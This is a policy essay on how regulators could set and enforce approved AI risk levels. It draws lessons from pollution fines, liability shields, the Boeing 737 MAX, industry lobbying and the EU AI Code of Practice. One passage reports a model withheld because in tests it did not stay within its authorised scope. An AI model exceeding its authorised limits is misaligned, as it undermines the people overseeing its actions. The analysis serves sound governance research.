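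To test whether fines contributed to this, the two economists examined what mills did after their state fined a different mill. Over the following year, discharges of organic matter fell by about 6% and discharges of solids by about 8%. Even mills far below their limits cut back, although those closer to the limits generally cut more. As a check, the economists shuffled the fines randomly among the mills, and the effect almost vanished.

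Managers of a mill that discharges well below its limit still worry about fines because they cannot control discharges exactly. Bad weather or broken equipment can push a month's total far above what they intended. About half of the violations for organic matter came from mills that usually discharged less than half of what they were allowed.

Shimshack and Ward express the saving from aiming slightly lower as

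P × F′(z)

Here z is the discharge the mill aims for and P is the chance that the state punishes a violation. F(z) is the fine the mill could expect if the state punished every violation, and F′(z) is how quickly that fine grows as z rises. A fine on another mill raises managers' estimate of P, so they aim for less discharge.

For example, suppose a mill is allowed to discharge up to 100 tonnes a month, and its actual discharges follow a bell curve around its target, with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. It will break the limit in about 31% of months if it aims for 90 tonnes, and in about 2% if it aims for 60.

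The fines look too small to explain much of this caution. The states issued 39, averaging about $32,700, while mills broke a limit in roughly 590 monthly reports. That is about $2,200 per violation, so aiming for 60 tonnes instead of 90 would save the imaginary mill only about $600 a month in fines. Shimshack and Ward suggest that other mills also learn from a fine that the regulator is willing to be tough, perhaps with much heavier penalties.

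They do not claim to explain why average discharges were so low in the first place. One theory is that mills buy oversized treatment equipment because they fear stricter limits, and that further reductions then cost almost nothing. In an earlier study, McClelland and Horowitz found organic discharges at about half the permitted level and rejected the idea that further reductions cost almost nothing. Other researchers found that a plant's environmental performance varied with the community around it, and that larger companies with more public contact were more likely to join a voluntary federal programme to reduce pollution.

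An approved AI risk level would create a similar margin only if someone other than the developer measured the risk and penalised any excess. If an independent assessor's estimate could be up to three times too high, a developer with a limit of one in 1,000 would have to aim for one in 3,000 to be sure of passing. But when the developer makes the estimate itself, uncertainty has the opposite effect, because it leaves room for a low estimate. The FRONTIER Act's fines would not create this margin, because they would mostly punish procedural failures.

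Some of the mills' extra reductions were a side effect. The same treatment removes both organic matter and solids, and the evidence suggests that mills cut solids partly because they were trying to avoid violations for organic matter. Similarly, an AI developer might install a monitoring tool to stay under a limit on cyber risk, and the tool might also catch people seeking help with a biological weapon.

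### Crash ratings

Car makers exceed legal minimums partly because buyers can see the difference. Since the late 1970s the US government has published results from crash tests that were harder than the law required, such as a frontal test at 35 miles per hour when the legal standard used 30. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, added a test in which only a front corner of the car hits a barrier. Three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two ratings, and many manufacturers then redesigned their cars to do better, although no federal standard required it. It's hard to tell how much the ratings improved safety, since manufacturers were also learning to build better cars.

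Ratings work for cars because the buyer is often the person who gets hurt. Buyers of AI models have a similar interest in avoiding some risks, and a bank will avoid a model that leaks its customers' records. But most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would never have bought the model, so buyers would have much less reason to pay extra for protection against one.

### What happened when companies became harder to sue?

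In 1988 a federal programme largely replaced lawsuits against vaccine makers with a compensation fund. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, used the change to test whether lawsuits had been making vaccines safer. They reasoned that if the FDA already requires more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce, lawsuits only raise prices, and removing them would make vaccines cheaper but no more dangerous.

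Vaccines became cheaper. The vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which had attracted many lawsuits over its pertussis component, fell 34% in price before tax after the programme began, from $11.78 to $7.73 in 2008 dollars. The price of a similar vaccine without that component rose slightly. The researchers found no sign that vaccines became more dangerous. Five vaccines introduced before the programme averaged 15.4 reported adverse events per 100,000 doses, compared with 9.28 for eight introduced later, a difference that could have been due to chance.

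The safety comparison is weak, as Philipson and colleagues partly acknowledge. Nobody checked whether the vaccines had caused the reported events, and the researchers estimated the number of doses from the number of children of the recommended age. Most of the newer vaccines protected against different diseases, and they might have been safer still if manufacturers had remained fully liable. For vaccines already on sale, the researchers inferred from the unchanged designs that safety had probably not changed.

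The programme also tied costs to injuries, which an immunity for AI developers might not do. A tax on each dose funded compensation averaging about $1 million per successful claimant. Until 1998 the tax reflected each vaccine's expected liability costs. It was $4.56 for the heavily litigated vaccine and $0.06 for the version without the pertussis component, and this difference may have given manufacturers some reason to develop a safer vaccine.

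Shielding manufacturers from liability can also make users more careful. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examines a 1994 law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once the planes were 18 years old. Tabarrok wrote in a Marginal Revolution post about the study, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), that the change was associated with a 13.6% fall in the probability of an accident, and that modest reductions in flying seem to explain much of it. Manufacturers had already built these planes, so the study shows how owners and pilots reacted but not whether manufacturers would design less safe planes.

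A hospital that could not sue an AI developer might likewise check the model's advice more carefully. But if hackers use a model to attack a chemical plant, the people living nearby can't protect themselves by using the model differently, and the hackers don't want to use it safely.

#### Medical devices after Riegel

Since the Riegel decision in 2008, makers of medical devices that passed the FDA's full review have been much harder to sue under state law. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after the decision, approvals in high-risk product categories increased relative to those in low-risk ones. Doctors' treatment choices also changed in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. Companies evidently respond when they become harder to sue, but the increase in approvals could mean that patients got useful devices sooner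 or that manufacturers took more chances.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) provides some evidence about safety from 45 leading device companies between 1995 and 2020. During mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a sued company became about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new device in the affected category. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. Companies also shifted their research towards safety during litigation, judging by keywords in their patents.

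Galasso and Luo also confirmed that lawsuits against fully reviewed devices fell after Riegel, relative to those against high-risk devices that had taken the FDA's shorter route. If lawsuits lead companies to make safer devices, the ruling probably removed some of that pressure, but the study did not directly test whether it did. The study also had no data on how many patients used each device, so reported injuries may have fallen because fewer people received the newer devices, or because doctors avoided using them on the sickest patients.

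#### Losing a compliance defence

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closest to testing the critics' argument, by studying the opposite change. The FDA moved some types of device, such as ventilator tubing, from its moderate-risk class to its lowest-risk class. Manufacturers of these devices no longer needed clearance for new versions, but lost the defence that they had met the FDA's requirements. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that the FDA had not reclassified at the time.

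Serious adverse events fell after the change. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, which are more likely to have enough money to pay damages. In a later round of deregulation, when manufacturers had already lost the defence, Rogers found no detectable change in safety. There was also no significant change when the FDA moved devices from its highest-risk class to the middle one, where manufacturers kept the defence. This pattern fits the theory that a compliance defence weakens a company's reason to make safer products.

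Competition may also have contributed to the improvement, since deregulation increased the number of new companies entering the market by 72%. The devices were also established products whose manufacturers already knew most of what could go wrong. Rogers found that easing regulation while people are still discovering how a product fails can raise risk, and frontier AI is at that early stage. The study is therefore a better argument against giving approved developers a legal defence than for removing advance approval.

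The vaccine and device studies may have different results because the FDA did not review the products equally thoroughly. Vaccines go through clinical trials, so the FDA may already have required more than lawsuits would have. Its shorter route for devices demands much less, so lawsuits can do more to reduce risk. Approving an AI risk level based on the developer's own estimate would be closer to the shorter route.

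Lawsuits can also help regulators learn about risks. Horvath argues in *Medical Device Dangers* that lawsuits give device makers a reason to pay for research into risks and disclose the results. If approval protected AI developers from lawsuits, regulators might have less evidence when they next reviewed the approved level.

### What have AI developers done without an approved level?

Developers have loosened their own limits when they didn't need an official's approval. OpenAI, for example, loosened its earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk". Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a rewrite in February dropped this pledge, so the company would no longer pause if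 it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may give outsiders more information but commit the company to less.

An approved level could help a developer in that position even if it gave the developer no reason to reduce risk further. Anthropic could not have loosened an approved commitment without asking the agency, and its competitors would have faced a limit too. Without an approved level, competition can lead developers to accept more risk, though the critics assume they would keep reducing it.

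Developers sometimes hold back models voluntarily. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI abandoned a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No American law required OpenAI to withhold it.

This is only one decision, and OpenAI made it without an approved risk level to cite in court. Customers also dislike software that exceeds its instructions, so the company had a commercial reason to wait. It might have less commercial reason to hold back a model that followed its customers' instructions but made a biological weapon slightly easier to build.

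### How can an approved level keep falling?

Legislators could schedule reductions in the approved risk level. For example, a law could allow a yearly risk of one in 1,000 in 2027, one in 2,000 from 2029 and one in 4,000 from 2031. A developer that found a good safeguard in 2027 would have a reason to install it early, because the developer would soon need it to meet the next limit.

The dates for lowering the approved risk level should be fixed in advance, so that a developer's good performance does not bring the next reduction closer. If officials tighten the limit whenever a company beats it, the company has a reason to hide how much safer it could be, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

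A schedule can still fail if the limit depends on estimates, because a developer could meet the 2029 limit by changing its assumptions. It would be more reliable to set targets for a safeguard that outsiders can test. For instance, a model's protections might have to withstand 100 hours of attacks by independent testers in 2027 and 200 hours in 2029. But nobody knows how capable models will be by then, and legislators may postpone a target that developers say they can't meet.

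Approvals could also expire, so the developer would have to show again that its risk level is reasonable. The paper mills' discharge permits work this way. Under the Clean Water Act, they last no more than five years, and a new permit generally cannot be weaker than the old one. However, agencies are often late in issuing new permits, and an old one can usually stay in force if the plant applied for renewal on time.

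An AI law would need to specify what happens when the agency is late in reassessing a model. If the model had to come off the market, the developer would suffer for the agency's delay. If the approval stayed in force, the developer would benefit from the delay and might try to prolong it. As a compromise, the law could let the developer keep selling the model but suspend any legal protection that came with the approval. Repeated assessments would not by themselves make the standard stricter, though. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments, for example, would apply the same test each time.

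A third remedy is to tie the approved level to the best practice in the industry. Suppose one developer invents a $100,000 tool that halves the remaining risk, and the rule gives its rivals a year to match it. The improvement then spreads even to judgment-proof companies. Officials can update the level once they recognise the invention, without having to predict it.

This works badly if every developer holds back. With so few frontier developers, each might avoid an expensive safeguard because adopting it would make it compulsory for all of them. The RISE Act's peer standard for model cards had the same weakness. Britain's duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable avoids this problem because it can require a safeguard that no competitor uses.

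Any of these rules should also cover a developer's total risk. If a developer releases ten models in a year, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about one in 100. The public's risk can therefore rise even if the limit for each model stays the same or falls.

### When is a fixed number better?

A fixed risk limit is better than one that keeps tightening when further reductions cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so a $200,000 safeguard that halved the risk would prevent only $5,000 of that. A tightening limit would make the developer waste money on such reductions that it could spend on a more serious danger.

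A fixed limit also helps companies plan and makes violations easier to prove. A developer choosing safeguards for a model that will take a year to build needs to know what the law will require on release. Courts and voters can compare companies more easily if the limit and the measurement method stay the same. Scheduled reductions keep much of this certainty, but a best-practice rule keeps less, because a developer might not know which of its rivals' safeguards it has to match.

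Officials can also weaken a flexible standard. The NRC proposed deleting ALARA while keeping its standard dose limits, which suggests that a vague duty may be easier to abandon than a numerical limit. Congress could protect against this by writing a maximum risk into the statute and letting the agency lower it, not raise it. But if new evidence showed that the maximum was unnecessarily strict, companies could not release useful models that exceeded it until Congress changed the law.

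## How can industry influence the approved number?

Developers would try to influence the maximum allowed risk whether Congress or an agency set it. They have a legitimate reason to take part, since nobody knows their models better, but officials' reliance on that knowledge could lead to regulatory capture. Even without bribery, officials might approve a lenient number because the company supplied all the evidence, or because they have come to see the problem as the company does.

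### Theories of capture

The best-known account is by the economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A favourable rule is worth a lot to the industry, while each voter loses too little to fight it.

An approved AI risk level fits this theory well. Suppose a developer persuades officials to approve a level it can meet without the $200,000 safeguard from the earlier example. The extra $500,000 of expected harm a year comes to about a seventh of a cent per American. The eventual victims would lose far more, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, so they cannot organise.

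One of Stigler's examples was an official number, the weight limit for trucks. By the early 1930s every state had one, and trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with trains. Across the country, limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were too long for trucks to compete, and where the roads were better. A legislature that cared only about road damage would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so industry pressure probably does not fully explain the differences in limits.

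Companies can also gain control through information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, observed that American agencies must consider everything people submit about a proposed rule, and that submissions can be as long as the senders like. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can therefore wear down its opponents with technical detail. Wagner argues that this can happen even if officials are determined to resist and the company does not intend it. A company can also withhold information, which may be easier for an AI developer because only its staff have full access to the model.

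Cultural capture happens when officials adopt the industry's outlook because they admire its leaders, move in the same circles or share its assumptions. It is hard to prove, and Engstrom (2013) objected that it starts to look like ordinary competition between ideas, because people can present almost any policy as good for the public.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars diagnose capture far too readily. In 1892, for example, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the federal railroad commission, because it would increasingly take the railroads' view. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what Olney expected.

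Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who claims capture should define the public interest in a way critics can challenge, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused much of the shift. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes the regulation worse but the regulation still does more good than harm.

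### How one model can have several risk numbers

A developer can lower its estimated risk without making its model any safer. In a hypothetical example, a model has a one in 125 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs at least $100 million, and the proposed limit is one in 1,000.

| Choice | Estimated yearly risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| Count every disaster above $100 million | 1 in 125 |
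| Count only disasters above $1 billion | 1 in 250 |
| Leave out harm that a rival's model would have enabled anyway | 1 in 500 |
| Assume that safeguards stop 90% of misuse, not 80% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Report the median expert's estimate, not the average | 1 in 2,000 |

The developer could defend each choice, but together they reduce the estimate to a sixteenth of the original.

Industry can influence the approved number through the choice of experts, because few people are qualified and many of them have worked for developers. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly risk at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.1 and 3 in 1,000. The average is one in 1,000 and the median is one in 2,000. If the developer leaves the expert with the highest estimate off the panel, the average also falls to one in 2,000.

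Under a test like the FRONTIER Act's, a developer can also influence the approved number by overstating its model's benefits. Suppose it says the model is worth $500 million a year to users, but they could get $450 million of that value from a rival's model. The new model adds only $50 million. If the developer excludes harm that rivals' models would have enabled anyway, it should also exclude the benefits they would have provided, but it has an incentive to exclude only the harm.

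Companies can also influence later revisions. A developer will ask for a higher limit when the current one delays a release, but it has little reason to tell officials that a safeguard has become cheaper. By the time officials reconsider the limit, businesses may rely on the model, and they will join the developer in opposing a stricter limit.

#### Why the first proposal matters

A developer that proposes its own risk level makes most of these choices before officials see the number. It lists the harms, sets the baseline and describes the tests, so everyone else has to argue about its assumptions. Officials who want a different method have to build one, and they often need data that only the developer holds.

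The proposed number can also act as an anchor, pulling the agency's own estimate toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this effect in 1974 with a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. People watched the wheel, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among those who saw 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. If a developer proposes one in 1,000 and the agency cuts it to one in 2,000, the agency will appear strict, even if its own staff would have started from one in 100,000.

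The law may strengthen this effect. An agency that rejects a proposal needs reasons that will hold up in court if the developer sues. Accepting the proposal is easier to defend, because the agency can rely on the developer's evidence and members of the public who might sue rarely have data of their own.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

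Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as American law allows. Officials cannot inspect every part of an airliner, and the company's engineers understand it best.

The FAA's limit on how often a failure may occur depends on how severe the failure would be. Its guidance allows a "catastrophic" failure up to once in a billion flight-hours, a "hazardous" one up to once in 10 million, and a "major" one up to once in 100,000. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. This made the acceptable probability 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure, without any change to the FAA's limits.

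Boeing assumed in its classification that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and correct it. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and had considered the result catastrophic. They found that Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA. During development, Boeing also increased the amount MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know.

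In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots.

This case is better evidence that officials depended on Boeing than that Boeing had captured them. They approved the aircraft partly because they lacked information, not because they had agreed to favour the company, and one aircraft does not establish the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss require. But a company that controls the classification and the test results can get a lenient outcome even when the limit is strict.

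An AI developer would have even more room to do this, because officials can check an aviation estimate against decades of accident records, and AI has no comparable record. Unlike Boeing's employees, the FRONTIER Act's IVOs would be independent of the industry, but they would still rely on the developer for payment and access.

Congress tightened the rules for delegating aircraft safety work to manufacturers in 2020. The FAA must now approve each new employee whom a manufacturer selects for this work, and it must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. An AI law could similarly require officials to check a developer's main assumptions, such as the share of misuse that its safeguards stop, before a private assessor relies on them.

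### How do AI companies influence policy?

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None of those contacted worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

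| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company leaders and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

The experts worried about agenda-setting partly because companies had published their own safety rules before legislators wrote any. They named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. One expert on EU policy thought the period before anyone drafts a law may be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. A developer that proposes its own risk level has the same advantage of going first.

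Most interviewees who discussed the content of policy feared weak regulation or none, rather than the strict rules Stigler had emphasised, which keep out competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them doubted that regulation could make it much harder for competitors to enter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

The study identifies the channels experts noticed but does not measure how much each one changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and people outside the companies may have assumed the worst about them. Most of the experts did not believe that the industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against that conclusion.

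#### Lobbying since 2024

Spending on advocacy has grown quickly since those interviews. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.15 million for the chipmaker Nvidia. The headline's $7.5 million total comes from a watchdog group and is higher because the companies used different accounting methods.

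These are records for the three companies but not for the technology industry. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) notes that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

Some of this lobbying directly concerns how officials would judge risk. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. That protection could help competitors warn each other about attacks, but if too broad, it could also help them agree on a lenient standard. Rules on the release of new models were also among the industry's main concerns in the first half of the year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

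Lobbying spending does not prove influence. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a disclosure does not show that any decision changed, or even whether the company supported a particular clause. AI companies have also lost important policy disputes. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports that they failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and that the government used export controls to block the spread of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.

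Written comments to federal agencies may give industry less influence than critics expect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. But it counted citations, so it would have missed test results that a company reported without citing a source. An agency approving a risk level would also probably receive the most important data in private.

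#### Elections and jobs

Election spending can be much larger than lobbying budgets. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

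In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is more than three times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. The industry is therefore paying for both sides of the argument, and both depend heavily on people and companies with a financial interest in the rules.

People also move between government and industry. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, before he became head of the White House science office in 2025. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested companies' models, joined Anthropic in 2025. Officials may hesitate to approve a strict limit if they hope to work for the company that must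 meet it. None of these moves shows that anyone made a biased decision, and governments need people who understand the technology. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected more such moves once there were rules to interpret.

### The White House accord and voluntary testing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

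The accord does not set an acceptable level of risk, so officials have not approved one. But the accord gives the companies control over most of the choices that would determine one. The auditors will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intended its filter to stop half of all attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and it stops half, the filter passes.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. If Congress did so, it would probably start from the companies' standards.

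The choice of auditor is another weakness. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors, though her company sells such assessments. Wei and colleagues described a subtler problem in which auditors may come to share companies' assumptions because they attend the same policy and standards events.

Officials have more independence when the government tests models itself. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department (and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Officials who test a model themselves can compare their results with the developer's, which the FAA could not do with a simulator result it had never seen. However, the agreements are voluntary, so officials have a reason to avoid upsetting companies that could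 withdraw. The agreements also do not let officials stop a release.

Two comparisons would show whether the companies control these arrangements. The first compares the standards they agree on under the accord with what they did before signing it. If the standards require nothing new, the accord has mostly just officially recognized existing practice. The second compares official test results with later release decisions. If officials report serious weaknesses and companies repeatedly release their models unchanged, the tests have little influence.

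### Would a captured number be worse than none?

Supporters of approval can reply that developers already set the number on their own, so even a slight improvement by officials would be better than the current arrangement.

This is a good argument if approval leaves liability unchanged. The result would be weak capture, where the limit is too lenient but still makes the most careless developers do more to reduce risk. The argument fails if approval also blocks lawsuits and the developer then drops safeguards it would otherwise have kept. That would be strong capture, because the public would have been safer without the approval. A government that doubts it can resist industry pressure should therefore be especially reluctant to attach legal protection to its approvals.

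Another reply is that an agency can develop its own expertise. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, writes that agencies struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. Borrowing staff from companies helps but creates conflicts of interest. Higher salaries, secure access to models and a rule against working for a developer soon after leaving the agency would help, although a strict rule might discourage good applicants. Since there are few frontier developers, an agency would not need thousands of experts. It could also publish its own method and a provisional limit before asking developers for proposals, to reduce the anchoring effect.

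Legislatures and courts are also open to influence. The campaign against Bores targeted a legislator, and companies can hire better lawyers than most claimants. But juries are harder to lobby because their members serve for one case, and lawyers for injured people have a strong reason to find any test results a company withheld. When an agency approves a number before any harm occurs, the developer faces no comparable opponent unless the law creates one, for example by funding experts to challenge the developer's estimate.

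Pressure can also come from people who want stricter limits than the public interest requires. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, health care and education among the groups whose economic interests AI threatens. These groups might support a very low risk limit to delay a competitor.

### Telling capture from reasonable agreement

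If an agency approves the one-in-1,000 limit that a developer proposed, it may have given in to the developer, or the proposal may have been good. The approved number is the same in both cases, so evidence of whether the agency gave in has to come from how officials reached that number.

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture first needs a measure of the public interest. The agency's staff could provide one by writing down the limit they would choose, and why, before seeing any proposal. The second requirement is a shift from that limit. If the staff chose one in 10,000 and the agency approved one in 1,000 without new evidence or a change in its reasoning, that would be suspicious. Investigators would then need to find that the developer caused the shift, for instance by withholding a bad test result, threatening to end voluntary access or offering an official a job, because the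 staff might otherwise have just changed their minds.

If officials agreed with the developer for good reasons, the records should show that they ran their own tests, rejected some of the developer's assumptions, and gave critics enough information to check the rest. If they still approved the developer's proposed risk of one in 1,000, the match would be weak evidence of capture.

Repeated approvals would provide better evidence of bias than a single one. Disasters are too rare to show whether an estimated risk of one in 1,000 was right, but officials can check the assumptions behind it. For example, a developer might claim that its safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts, and independent testers might later find that they stop 60%. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, ten in a row that favoured developers would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. That would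 be strong evidence of biased estimates, and officials who kept accepting them would need to explain why. Such a pattern would not prove that developers meant to mislead, because engineers can also be too optimistic about their own work.

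## How much did industry shape the EU code of practice, and what protection does signing it give?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its writers published three drafts before the final version, so outsiders have some of the records they need to judge industry's influence.

Article 55 of the Act covers models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers must test these models, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not specify how much risk is too much, and the code was supposed to supply the detail.

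In September 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 independent experts to write the code of practice. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who wrote the paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part in the consultations. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts received 427 submissions before they began drafting, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The three drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

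### Each developer writes its own test

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each signatory is asked to write a framework for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The framework must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people.

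For each of these, the developer defines "tiers" based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.

It must also leave a safety margin. For example, a developer might decide that cyber risk becomes unacceptable once a model can break into half of a set of well-defended test networks. If its testers may be underestimating the model's success rate by ten percentage points, the developer should act at 40%. The developer can release the model only if it finds every risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

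The company sends its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of approving it. It also sends a report on each model, normally by the day of release. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. The AI Office does not have to approve either document before the model goes on sale.

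Developers have to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they can do so in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely", so the regulator may never see a number. The tiers are defined by a model's capabilities rather than by its level of risk.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that writing the criteria down in advance stops them from adjusting that level just before a release. This does constrain developers, but only to a limited extent, because they can still revise their frameworks if they record how and why and send the new version to the AI Office.

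### What changed between the drafts

The first draft is the best baseline, because the experts wrote it before most of the lobbying over specific wording. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) is vaguer than the final code in several commitments and stricter in others.

| Subject | First draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, automated AI research, large-scale discrimination | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
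| Acceptable risk | Keep risk below an "intolerable" level and describe how to minimise it further | Meet the developer's own criteria, with a safety margin |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Could justify a release | Not mentioned |
| Independent testing before release | "Sufficient" testing, for example by the AI Office | Required, with two exceptions |
| Officials' part in release decisions | Developer explains when it needs outside input or "authorisation" | Developer explains whether outside input influences it |
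| Report on each model | Sent before the decision to release | Sent by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| First report of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

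The experts moved automated AI research into the definition of loss of control, so developers still have to consider it. But discrimination is now only one of many examples that developers draw on when they look for further risks. The third draft had already cut the list of compulsory risk categories to four.

The rules on independent testing became more detailed but easier to avoid. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter a lot while there are few qualified evaluators, and a developer that offers poor terms might find nobody. But after release, developers must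 give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to one with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

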